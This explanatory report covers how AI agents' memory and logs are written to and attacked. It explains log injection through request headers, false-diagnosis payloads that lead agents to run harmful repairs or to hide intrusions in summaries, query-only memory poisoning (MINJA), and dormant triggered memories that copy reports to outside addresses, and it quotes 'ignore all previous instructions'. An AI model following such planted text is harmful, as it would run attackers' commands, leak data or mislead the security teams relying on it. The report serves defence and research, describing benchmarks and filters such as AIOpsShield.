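# Who may write to the memory and logs an AI agent later trusts, and how those records are protected

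## What are an agent's memory and logs, and who writes to them?

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop. When the model's output requests a tool, such as a database query or a web fetch, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, so anything the agent knows about earlier work must come from text the harness supplies. Some of that text comes from records: notes the agent saved, summaries of past conversations, and logs of what it and other systems did. The agent uses these records to decide what to do next, so anyone who can get text into them has some influence over its actions.

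### A support agent in two sessions

Suppose an online shop runs a customer support agent. On Monday a customer writes that order XYZ-123 arrived damaged. The harness builds a prompt from the shop's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant memories and the customer's message. This text goes into the context window, which is all the model has to work from. The model asks to look up the order, and the harness runs the lookup and appends the result. The model then asks for the carrier's tracking page, and the harness appends that too. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agents' memory, describes this loop, in which each round of generation and tool use lengthens the context. Finally the model requests a replacement shipment and writes a reply to the customer.

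When the session closes, the system saves a summary. AWS's *How it works*, part of the documentation for Amazon's agent-building service AgentCore, gives a sample summary along these lines: the user reported an issue with the order and the agent initiated a replacement. When the customer comes back a week later, the new session starts with an empty context. The harness retrieves the summary, so the agent can check on the shipment instead of sending a third pair of shoes. The agent's only basis for this is one line of text, and if that line had said that a manager promised a full refund, the agent would have had the same kind of reason to pay one.

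Products differ in what triggers saving and retrieving memories. In the design that Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents, the model issues requests to create, edit or read files in a memory directory. Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to every prompt that uses the tool, telling the model to view that directory before doing anything else. In the documentation's customer-ticket example, the model finds files on service guidelines and refund policies there, and reads the guidelines before it helps with the ticket. In AgentCore, the developer's code stores each message as an event, and a background process later extracts long-term records from the events, according to AWS's *Memory types*. An older Amazon product generates a summary after the session ends and loads the user's whole memory into the next one, according to AWS's *View memory sessions*. In the agent framework that *NVIDIA-labs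 OO Agents* (2026) presents, the model can search its memory with tools, and the harness also inserts memories that match recent events before each turn, whether or not the model requested them.

### The stores and the transfers between them

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, sort what an agent reads and writes into four stores:

- The working context is the current prompt, together with the cache of intermediate computations (the KV cache) that the server running the model keeps for it.
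- Session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt.
- Persistent memory holds records that outlast the run, including accounts of past events, facts and procedures.
- The environment is whatever the agent acts on. For the support agent it includes the order database, the carrier's website and the shop's servers with their logs.

The harness's own control records are separate from all of these. They consist of the approvals currently in force and an append-only audit log, a record of events that the harness can add to but nobody should edit. Shah and Kathrotia want these records kept in a store that the agent cannot modify, because the agent can change its environment and persistent memory, and a rollback to an earlier state truncates the session history.

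Transfers move text between the stores. On Monday, the harness loaded instructions and memories into the prompt (context assembly), tool results entered the context (observation), the replacement order changed the environment (action), and the summary went into persistent memory (memory write). A longer session would also involve compaction, in which the harness replaces older turns with a short summary or a placeholder to save space. Other transfers include consolidation, which merges entries in memory; rollback, which restores an earlier state; and delegation, which passes a task and some of the state to another agent.

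A transfer can fail by letting in unchecked content. If the carrier's page contains a false statement or a hidden instruction, the observation brings it into the context, and a memory write can then bring it into next week's session.

A transfer can also lose information when it rewrites content. For example, a summary may leave out the customer's request that the shop not use an old address. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on a suite called ConPACT, in which compaction methods kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them preserved most of them.

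Finally, a transfer can restore state incompletely. An operator who undoes a bad session may reset the order database but forget the memory entry that the session wrote. Leftover state can also remain in the server's cache, where it is harder to see. Shah and Kathrotia report one set of experiments on seven families of openly available models, in which the server kept cached computations from steps that the harness had abandoned. In 25 of the 63 cases audited, those computations altered a decision that should have been protected, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache resolved every failure, and the problem arises only where the server keeps its cache after a step is aborted.

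To test whether recording these transfers helps to explain failures, Shah and Kathrotia ran 120 multi-step runs with deliberately injected faults. A log of tool calls alone was enough to trace the failure to the step that caused it in 16.7% of runs. Records made at every transfer were enough in 98.3%, but in only 48.3% without the fields that link each piece of text to its sources. The records had been designed to expose these kinds of faults, so the percentages are weak evidence about live systems. The drop is more informative, because it shows that locating about half of the causes depended on those links.

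The division between these stores is logical, so they can sit in the same place. In the systems that *Memorix* describes, persistent memory consists of ordinary files in the project directory or in shared locations. A coding agent's memory and its environment may then share a disk, and a program with permission to write to one may be able to write to the other. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposal for managing agents at the operating-system level, also separates append-only execution records from what the agent remembers, but it puts retrieved documents and tool content in a class of their own. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, adds that a tool result or an approval becomes memory only once something writes it into persistent state, so a misleading tracking page affects only Monday's session unless something saves it there.

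### Who chooses the text, and who writes it

For nearly every entry in an agent's memory or logs, one party chooses the exact text and another saves it.

| Source | Bytes it chooses | What performs the write | Where the text can end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The message | The harness | Working context and session history; persistent memory, through a summary or extraction |
| Model | Replies, tool arguments, notes, summaries | The harness, or a tool that it runs | All four stores; tool arguments also appear in the control records |
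| Tool | Its result, except for text it passes on from elsewhere | The harness | Working context and session history; persistent memory, if a summary repeats it |
| Web page | All of the page's text, through its author | The publisher's server; then the fetch tool and the harness | Environment, then working context and session history; persistent memory, if a summary repeats it |
| Other agents | Messages, returned results, shared notes | The receiving harness, or the service that runs a shared store | Working context and session history; shared persistent memory |
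| Operator | Instructions, rule files, tool descriptions, approvals | The operator, or the harness on the operator's behalf | Working context, environment, control records |
| Outside client | The contents of a request to a server | The server's logging code | A log in the environment; working context, once an agent reads that log |

Anthropic's design makes the split explicit, because the model only requests a memory operation and the developer's application carries it out. In AgentCore, the developer's code likewise adds events to memory, according to AWS's *Use short-term memory*. An access rule that checks only which program performed the write can't distinguish between the summaries the shop's agent saves, because the harness writes them all. The words in a summary may have come from the customer, the order database, the carrier's page or the model.

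*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways content enters long-term memory: explicit instructions from the user, summaries of the dialogue, observations of the environment, and sharing between agents. The user asks for the entry only in the first case.

A developer's settings affect how much of each source reaches memory, though the developer may have chosen them for other reasons. AgentCore's standard method for extracting facts reads only messages labelled as the user's or the assistant's, and its built-in prompt tells the extracting model to take facts only from the user's messages. For episodic memory, which condenses whole interactions into reusable lessons, AWS recommends storing tool results as well. Leaving tool results out keeps a web page's text from entering memory directly, but the text could still enter if a customer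 pasted it into a message. AWS also warns that lessons drawn from episodes can span several users, and advises developers to consider the privacy implications. This sharing matters for integrity too, because one customer's words could shape a lesson that the agent reads while serving another.

Even the control records can contain other people's text. Only the harness writes the audit log, but an entry about a tool call may include the call's arguments, which the model chose, possibly just after reading a stranger's web page.

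### When a log becomes an input

Logs were originally evidence that engineers read after a failure to establish what had happened. If an agent reads a log to diagnose a fault or resume a task, the log's contents also become part of the agent's prompt.

Suppose the customer's payment fails and the support agent consults the checkout server's error log. Anyone who has sent that server a request may have written some of the text in the log. The log can accurately record that a request arrived and still carry a stranger's words to the model. The stranger doesn't need access to the stored file and doesn't change it after the server writes it. Shah and Kathrotia make the same point about telemetry, the stream of measurements and logs that running systems emit, and cite experiments in which planted telemetry steered agents into compromising the systems they managed.

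Discussions of trustworthy records often fail to distinguish three properties of an entry: that it is unaltered, that its writer is known, and that its content is true. An entry can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose an entry in an agent's memory reads "A manager approved a refund for order XYZ-123." The entry is unaltered if its bytes are the ones first written. Its writer is known if someone can establish which principal produced it. A principal is an identity that can be held responsible for a write, such as a user, an agent, a tool or a service. The entry is true if the manager did approve the refund.

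AgentCore's events, for example, are immutable and timestamped, and each belongs to an identified actor, which can be a person, another agent or a system. A customer who lies about the refund still produces an immutable, correctly attributed event, because these properties address alteration and attribution but not truth. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a benchmark for agents that adopt their users' mistaken claims, tracks where such a claim is saved, which can be a user profile, general memory or a reusable procedure. Its second session never receives the transcript of the first, so the claim can reach it only through saved files.

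An entry can misstate its own source, because whoever supplied its content could also have supplied the line that names the source. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line defeated a simple source check on most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to have the harness tie each tool result to the call that produced it and ignore any statement of origin in the result itself.

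Truth is harder to check because it depends on something outside the record, which for the refund might be the approval in the shop's own system. Lin and colleagues propose five requirements for governing memory, including that every entry come from an authenticated source with permission to write and that its history remain traceable. None of the five requires the content to be true. Shah and Kathrotia consider a truth check on memory writes feasible where a test exists, as it often does for code, but an open problem elsewhere, which would include a customer's account of a phone call.

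### Prompt injection, hashes, authentication codes and signatures

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content that an agent will later read, such as an email, a web page, a document or its metadata, and the agent follows them. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, a 2025 article by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, explains that both work because language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only process. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one agent followed injected instructions in about a quarter of the test cases. If the agent's memory stores a summary containing the instruction, the attack can continue in later sessions, even if the agent never opens the original page again.

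A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the shop keeps the hash of Monday's summary, it can compute the hash again next week and compare the two to check whether the summary has changed. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can replace both the summary and the stored hash can make them match. Some logs include the hash of each entry in the next one, which links the entries into a chain.

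A message authentication code is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. HMAC is a common kind, built from a hash function. Producing or checking a valid tag requires the key, so a valid tag on the summary shows that a key holder made it for exactly these bytes. If the harness and the memory service both hold the key, the tag doesn't show which of them made it. Shah and Kathrotia also suggest using HMACs to hide sensitive identifiers in audit records, because with a plain hash, an outsider could hash likely identifiers and look for a match.

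The signer makes a digital signature with a private key, which they keep, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An outside auditor could thus verify the shop's records without being able to forge them. If only the harness holds the private key, a valid signature on the summary shows that the harness signed those exact bytes, but the sentence about the refund could still have come from a web page.

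## What happens when an agent reads a log an attacker has written to?

Engineers want the checkout server's error log to include what the customer's browser sent, because that data often shows why a payment failed. So text from strangers ends up in the log, and it is more dangerous when the agent reading it has permission to run commands.

### How an outsider's text gets into a log

The sender of a web request chooses much of its text, including the address of the page, the contents of forms, the username in a login attempt, and the User-Agent header, in which a browser or other program identifies itself. When a request fails, the application usually logs the failure along with the input that caused it. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this logging to target agents that run IT systems. Its experiments with planted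 telemetry are the ones Shah and Kathrotia cite.

The attack program sends requests that are meant to fail, with the attacker's text in every field it can change, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which fields the log records. On one test application, a small social network, a request for a nonexistent page left the attacker's text in the logged path and in the header that names the referring page. An attempt to follow a nonexistent user put the invented username into another entry. In all, Pasquini and colleagues report, 120 requests produced 29 entries containing the attacker's text.

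Developers have long known about a related weakness, log injection, which is listed as CWE-117 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. If a program writes untrusted input to a log unchanged, an attacker can use line breaks or control characters to forge an entry or cut one short, often to hide an intrusion. The usual fix is to escape those characters so that input from one request can't look like several entries.

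Strict formatting helps much less when the reader is a language model. The telemetry attack leaves the log's format intact. A username field that contains a whole sentence is still valid, and the model reads the sentence. Penligent, a security vendor, notes that ordinary log injection mostly causes trouble for people investigating an incident, whereas an agent may reason from the planted text.

### Debugging agents that run commands from logs

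*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often agents follow instructions in log entries. The benchmark has 42 entries in real Amazon cloud resources, including application logs, error reports, software build output and records of account activity. Ten entries are benign. The other 32 contain commands that would, for example, widen an account's permissions or copy data out, and six of them would run the attacker's own code on the machine. The agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands, but the test harness intercepted every command, so none caused harm.

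Shah tested eight models in April 2026 under three sets of standing instructions. The "active" version told the model it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" version added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes, and the "encouraged" version told it to execute fixes directly. Shah ran each attack entry five times, for a total of 160 trials per model under each set of instructions.

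| Model | Ran the injected command verbatim (active) | Ran any dangerous command (active) | Ran a dangerous command on benign entries (active) | Flagged the injection (active) | Ran the injected command verbatim (passive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9.4% | 0% |
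| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 71.9% | 0% |

Telling the model not to execute fixes is easy and worked well for seven of the eight models, but Llama still ran the injected command in 30% of trials. The instruction also limits a repair agent to reporting problems, which is a drawback if the operator wanted repairs.

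Noticing an injection and resisting it turned out to be different abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 72% of trials and never ran the injected command, but in 19% it ran a different dangerous command that it had come up with itself. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a command as suspicious, removed the address it would have sent data to, and ran the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

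Sonnet ran no dangerous commands on the benign entries, so the injected text probably did affect its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on benign entries than on attacks, so its 15.6% may simply reflect a readiness to make repairs. Llama ran them on 44% of the benign trials. Some benign entries were reports of resolved incidents that listed the steps taken, and an agent that repeats such steps can do damage with no attacker involved.

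The absolute rates are less certain than the differences between models. Shah wrote the log entries by hand, used unvalidated text patterns to decide which commands counted as dangerous, and gave the agents tools that accept any command. Production agents may have narrower tools, and an agent that can only read logs can't run an injected command.

### Text that passes for a diagnosis

GPT-4o resisted a log entry with an obvious "system override" marker in all five trials, but obeyed one written in the style of a company repair procedure in all five. Devstral 2 cited the log as its justification, saying that it documented the solution.

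Pasquini and colleagues built their attack around this weakness. Their planted text gives a plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair, such as going back to an older version of a program that has a known security hole. It contains no instruction to abandon the task. The failed requests that carry the text also set off an alert about the number of errors. The alert starts the agent, which then collects the logs containing the planted text.

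The researchers tried this on three demonstration applications, with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials. A separate language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The attack succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). Among the applications, the success rate was lowest for hotel booking (82%), because an outsider could only get text into the recorded web addresses, where encoding garbled it.

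By contrast, ten standard injection phrases like "ignore all previous instructions" never succeeded, even in the setup that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in over half of those runs.

A human reviewer may also miss the false diagnosis, because the agents often added accurate details they had looked up themselves, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer asked to approve the repair would see these correct facts next to the invented cause.

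Products that scan text for injections did badly in both studies. In LogJack, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attack entries, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source classifier caught one and wrongly flagged a benign entry. Amazon's product doesn't inspect tool results. The scanners did detect the same payloads when Shah removed the surrounding log format. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all of the planted text, and a third detector caught 15%. According to Shah, these classifiers learned to recognise blunt phrases, and timestamps, error codes and procedure numbers make a command look like routine operations. Google told Shah that such bypasses fall outside its reward programme for security reports.

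### Later tests on newer models

Several of the models in these experiments are now old, and later tests of newer ones use other channels. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 40 command-line tasks. The attacks planted instructions in files, file names, configuration, archives and terminal output, the last of which is closest to a log. They succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model. As in LogJack, instructions to the model helped more than scanners did. On a set of especially effective attacks, hardening the prompt cut mean success from 58.2% to 14.3%, though it also reduced task performance by an amount that varied by model. Chat-safety classifiers still let about 44% of those attacks through.

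The best recent models do much better on general injection tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that on one such benchmark, an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for repeated attempts is more relevant to logs, because anyone who can reach a public server can send it hundreds of requests, and only one needs to work.

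### Agents that only classify and summarise

A planted entry can do harm even if the agent runs no commands. Security teams use language models to sort alerts and summarise incidents, and much of what those models read comes from the intruder. In the same request that attempts a break-in, the intruder can include an instruction telling the model to call the request harmless.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on gpt-4o-mini, an older and small OpenAI model. The model had three tasks: label each log entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. The planted text took four forms:

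- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note supposedly from a security administrator
- an imitation of the log's own structure, so that the entry appears to end and a verdict appears to follow
- an instruction made to look like encoded data.

Pandey and Bhujang ran every combination with no defence and with each of three defences. The first put each field inside labelled tags and told the model that field values were untrusted. The second added a filter that removed suspicious keywords. The third used the tags and restricted the output to a few fixed options. This gave 48 conditions, each with 200 synthetic logs, 120 of which recorded attacks.

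Direct orders never got a malicious entry labelled benign, but a false claim of authority did so 68% of the time without a defence. The rate was 15% with tags, 22% with the filter and 33% with fixed options. Fixed options can't undo the false claim's influence, because the model has already read the claim when it picks an option.

Summaries were the most vulnerable to attack. Imitating the log's structure succeeded in 96% of cases without a defence, in 75% with tags, in 27% with the filter and in 38% with fixed options. A model makes a single decision when it labels an entry, but a summary requires many, including which evidence to mention and how to express doubt, and an attacker benefits if any of them goes wrong. Most of the successful attacks produced a summary that omitted the attack or played it down without explicitly labelling it "benign". A monitor that searched for false labels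 would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks.

Part of the gap between tasks comes from the scoring, because an omission counted as a success for the attacker only in summaries. Across all tasks and forms of attack, mean success fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed options, but these averages include two forms that rarely or never worked, and an attacker would choose the other two.

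The forms of attack that work also change as models change. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published results. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in labelling, but the real rate was zero. Their own results, from one model on synthetic logs, could also become outdated.

### OpenClaw and other products

A case from February 2026 shows how easily the conditions for such an attack arise in real software. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can have access to its owner's email, files and command line. Researchers at the security company Eye Security were setting up a copy and asked it to help fix their configuration, which it did by reading its own logs. *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the researchers then noticed raw header values from outside clients in those logs.

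OpenClaw's gateway wrote two headers, Origin and User-Agent, to the log whenever a client disconnected before completing the connection. The client didn't have to log in, and the researchers found it could send almost 14,800 characters. So an attacker could leave a long message in the log of any exposed installation and wait for the owner to ask the agent for help with a fault. Eye Security cites scan data showing more than 10,000 installations reachable from the internet.

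The flaw's practical severity was low. The researchers could not reliably get the assistant to act on their text, and it warned them of a possible injection when it read their test payload. *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026) quotes OpenClaw's advisory as saying that the impact is limited if nobody feeds the logs to a language model or other automation. The flaw received no CVE number, the standard identifier for published vulnerabilities. Still, one detected payload is weak evidence of safety, because the wording of the planted text mattered so much in the other tests.

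GitLab's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), lists the flaw as affecting versions before 2026.2.13. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22438*, the fix removes control and formatting characters from the header values and limits their length. The limit leaves less room for a payload, but a short sentence in plain words would presumably still get through. Eye Security also advised keeping agents from reading raw logs that contain untrusted input.

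Larger vendors have had the same problem. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a flaw, since fixed, in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises log entries for cloud customers. An attacker could put instructions in a User-Agent header, and the assistant would follow them when a customer asked about the logs. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* reports that planted log text could make security assistants hide attacks or invent them. LevelBlue later named Microsoft as the vendor in one of its scenarios, and its *Scenario 3* says Microsoft did not consider the issue serious enough for immediate servicing. Slides from a 2026 talk at the security conference Black Hat say that attackers have tried injections against AI-based analysis, and reproduce one that asks for a summary ignoring obvious signs of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords.

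### Removing untrusted values before the agent reads them

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield. It removes any part of a log entry that an outsider could have written, without trying to recognise malicious wording, and leaves the rest in place.

Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the attack program against their own application, with a harmless marker in place of the payload. Any log entry, measurement or request trace that contains the marker has a field an outsider can fill. The tool uses these records to derive templates that separate untrusted fields, such as a username, from trusted ones, such as an error code. A language model drafts the templates for loosely structured logs, and the researchers recommend that a person check them.

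When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still link a hundred errors to one user. The stored log keeps the original text for human investigators, whereas OpenClaw's fix alters the values before they reach the log.

None of the earlier attacks succeeded with this filter in place. Rewording the payload wouldn't help an attacker, because the filter discards the whole value. The filter had little effect on the agent's success rate in a limited test of 12 fault-finding tasks, each run three times. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 with it.

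The attacker's text still gets through the filter if the setup misses a field that an outsider can fill, or if an entry has no regular structure to match. The filter also doesn't block attacks by other routes, such as a malicious tool.

A more basic limit is that the method assumes the agent can do its job without the users' text. It often can when looking for a misconfigured port, but in security work the intruder's exact words are often the evidence. A filter that replaced an attempted database attack with "Referrer_url#16" could remove the reason for raising an alarm. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to also work against security teams' agents, but they tested the defence only on IT operations.

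### Why an intact log doesn't help

None of these attacks altered an entry after the system had written it. OpenClaw's log accurately recorded the headers a client sent, and *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on automated intrusion investigation, says cloud providers should record requests just as accurately.

Tamper-evident logs serve a different purpose, which is to reveal later changes, such as an intruder erasing the traces of a break-in. Even if OpenClaw's gateway had signed every entry and linked them all in a hash chain, the assistant would still have read the attacker's message. The signatures would have been valid and the chain unbroken, because the gateway had in fact received that message.

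## How does false content get into an agent's memory?

OpenClaw's gateway logged whatever a client sent. Long-term memory is usually more selective, because the model or the harness first chooses what to keep, and an entry has no effect until a later session loads it. Planting a false memory therefore takes more steps than planting text in a log, but the false memory can affect the agent weeks later, in a session the attacker never interacts with.

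### From a web page to a bad recommendation

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* retells an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom states that a firm called ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider. When an airline cancels the user's flight a month later, the assistant recommends that firm.

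The false claim has to get through five stages:

1. The agent reads the page, and its text extractor passes on the hidden text along with the visible text.
2. The model judges the claim worth keeping, since it looks like a useful fact about travel arrangements.
3. The harness stores the claim, perhaps in a shorter or reworded form.
4. The user asks about the cancelled flight, and the harness retrieves the entry because it concerns the same subject.
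5. The model acts on the entry as something it already knew.

Memory poisoning requires the agent to read the attacker's text only once, whereas an attack within one session works only while the text is in the context. In O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia points out that the agent may act on the planted text weeks later.

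The delay also makes the attack hard to catch. Nothing harmful happens when the false content is planted, and the harm comes later, when the user asks an honest question. Lin and colleagues note that a detector that looks at single turns can't observe both the planting and the harm.

Two researchers at the University of Calgary studied this delay in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, and one of them describes the work in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. They tried four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. The article gives no success rates.

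### Attackers who can write to the store

The early research assumed an attacker with direct access to the memory store. The best-known example is AgentPoison (2024). Many retrieval systems convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the entries whose numbers are closest to the query's. AgentPoison searches for a trigger phrase that exploits this matching. The agent retrieves the poisoned entries whenever the trigger appears in a user's instruction, according to *MemoryGraft* (2025), which describes a later attack that plants false records of success. According to Lin and colleagues, AgentPoison succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned.

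That result shows that an attacker who can write to the store needs only a few bad entries. But the attack assumes that the attacker has already got past the system's main protection and that another person's query will contain the trigger phrase. Later researchers dropped both assumptions.

### Attackers who can only send queries

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack carried out by an ordinary user. One target was an agent that looks up patient records. The agent saves each query with the reasoning it used to answer it. When it answers a new query, it retrieves similar saved queries and their reasoning as worked examples. The attacker wants the agent to fetch patient B's data whenever anyone asks about patient A.

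The attacker can write queries but not the agent's reasoning, so the attack gets the agent to write the false reasoning itself:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a note that A's data is now stored under B. The agent repeats this in its reasoning and looks up B, and the harness saves the whole exchange.
2. The attacker asks again with a slightly shorter note. The agent now has its own earlier answer as an example, so it needs less prompting to reason the same way.
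3. After several rounds the note is gone. The saved record pairs a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B.

The last record is the most useful to the attacker. Its question looks like one a doctor would ask, so a doctor's real question is likely to retrieve it.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the planted reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries (the injection success rate). That reasoning then appeared in the answers to an average of 76.8% of later test queries about the victim, in this case patient A (the attack success rate). The attack success rate varied much more than the injection success rate, from 57.0% on one health database to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent.

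An operator would have trouble noticing the attack. Performance on unrelated queries barely changed, except on the multiple-choice questions, where it fell by 10 percentage points. Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to flag malicious queries. With a prompt written specifically for this attack, it caught 131 of 135 on one health database but none on the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 123 of those 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

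MINJA depends on all users sharing one memory store. If each user has a separate store, the attacker has to get into the victim's account first. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common because agents work better with more examples, and that hijacking an account is still easier than gaining a designer's access to the system. Even so, separate stores would remove the attack's main advantage, that any user can carry it out.

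### Content the agent merely reads

An attacker may not need an account. Lin and colleagues describe an attack called eTAMP that only requires changing a web page the agent visits during normal work. *Hidden in Memory* studies a similar attack in which a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store a made-up fact about its user.

The most systematic treatment comes from Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They assume an outsider who can't see the memory, pose as the user or find out which model the agent runs on. They distinguish four channels through which such a person's text can reach long-term memory:

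- **Explicit instruction.** The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- **Standing policy.** The agent's own instructions tell it to save relevant information, and the text looks relevant.
- **Compaction.** The text survives when the harness condenses a long history into memory.
- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure, including any step the attacker suggested.

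Dash and colleagues trace the attacks to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which have vague rules about what to save and compaction instructions that treat all sources alike. The other five are in the system's design. Once the agent decides to save an entry, the system stores it without checking it. Text from every source shares one context, and an outsider can trigger compaction by supplying a long text. The system doesn't inspect new procedures either, and an agent that refines its own procedures may build further steps around a planted one.

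To measure the risk, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After the first session, a separate model checked whether the attacker's instruction had been saved in the memory store. They call the share of cases where the instruction was saved the attack success rate, although the agent hasn't yet done anything harmful. In a second session, the agent received a related question. The retrieval success rate is the share of *saved* instructions that affected the agent's response.

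Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that got through the whole chain, shown in the "overall" columns below.

| Attack | Example | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed once saved | OpenClaw: overall | Hermes: saved | Hermes: followed once saved | Hermes: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | "Remember" that the user prefers to skip two-factor login | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
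| Conditional command | If the user answers "yes", save an exemption from two-factor login | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | Several wordings of the claim that returning users skip two-factor login | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | Wi-Fi users must re-enter their password at the attacker's address | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
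| False record of success | A past task that downloaded its settings from the attacker's address | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Planted step in a procedure | The same download, which the agent turns into a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

On average across attack types, about 5% of attempts got through the whole chain on OpenClaw and about 43% on Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. Some of OpenClaw's resistance may therefore come from not consulting its memory, which would also make it less useful for legitimate tasks.

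The percentages could change with another model. In the email, Slack and web cases, the agent also received the attacker's text in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction not to trust it. A deployed agent would fetch the text with a tool and might see no such warning.

Scanners for prompt injection helped, but less against the attacks that mattered most, which looked like ordinary facts or records. The best of four scanners detected 68% of all attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with telltale wording or repetition, but only 43% of the ordinary-looking ones. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't improve its detection rate. A sentence about Wi-Fi passwords contains no suspicious command, and a scanner has little basis for flagging it without the company's real login address.

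### False memories in pieces

An attack is harder to catch by filtering each new entry if no single entry is harmful. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,227 hand-checked cases at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, one entry contains the whole attack, such as a claim that a company's software interface has moved to the attacker's address.

At the second level, the attacker spreads the claim over several sessions. The attacker writes in one entry that the company has two deployment environments, in another that the new one is faster, and in a third what its address is. These entries mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together.

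At the third level, an entry stays dormant until a particular task comes up. In one example, a request for the end-of-month financial report triggers an entry that tells the agent to copy the report to an outside address.

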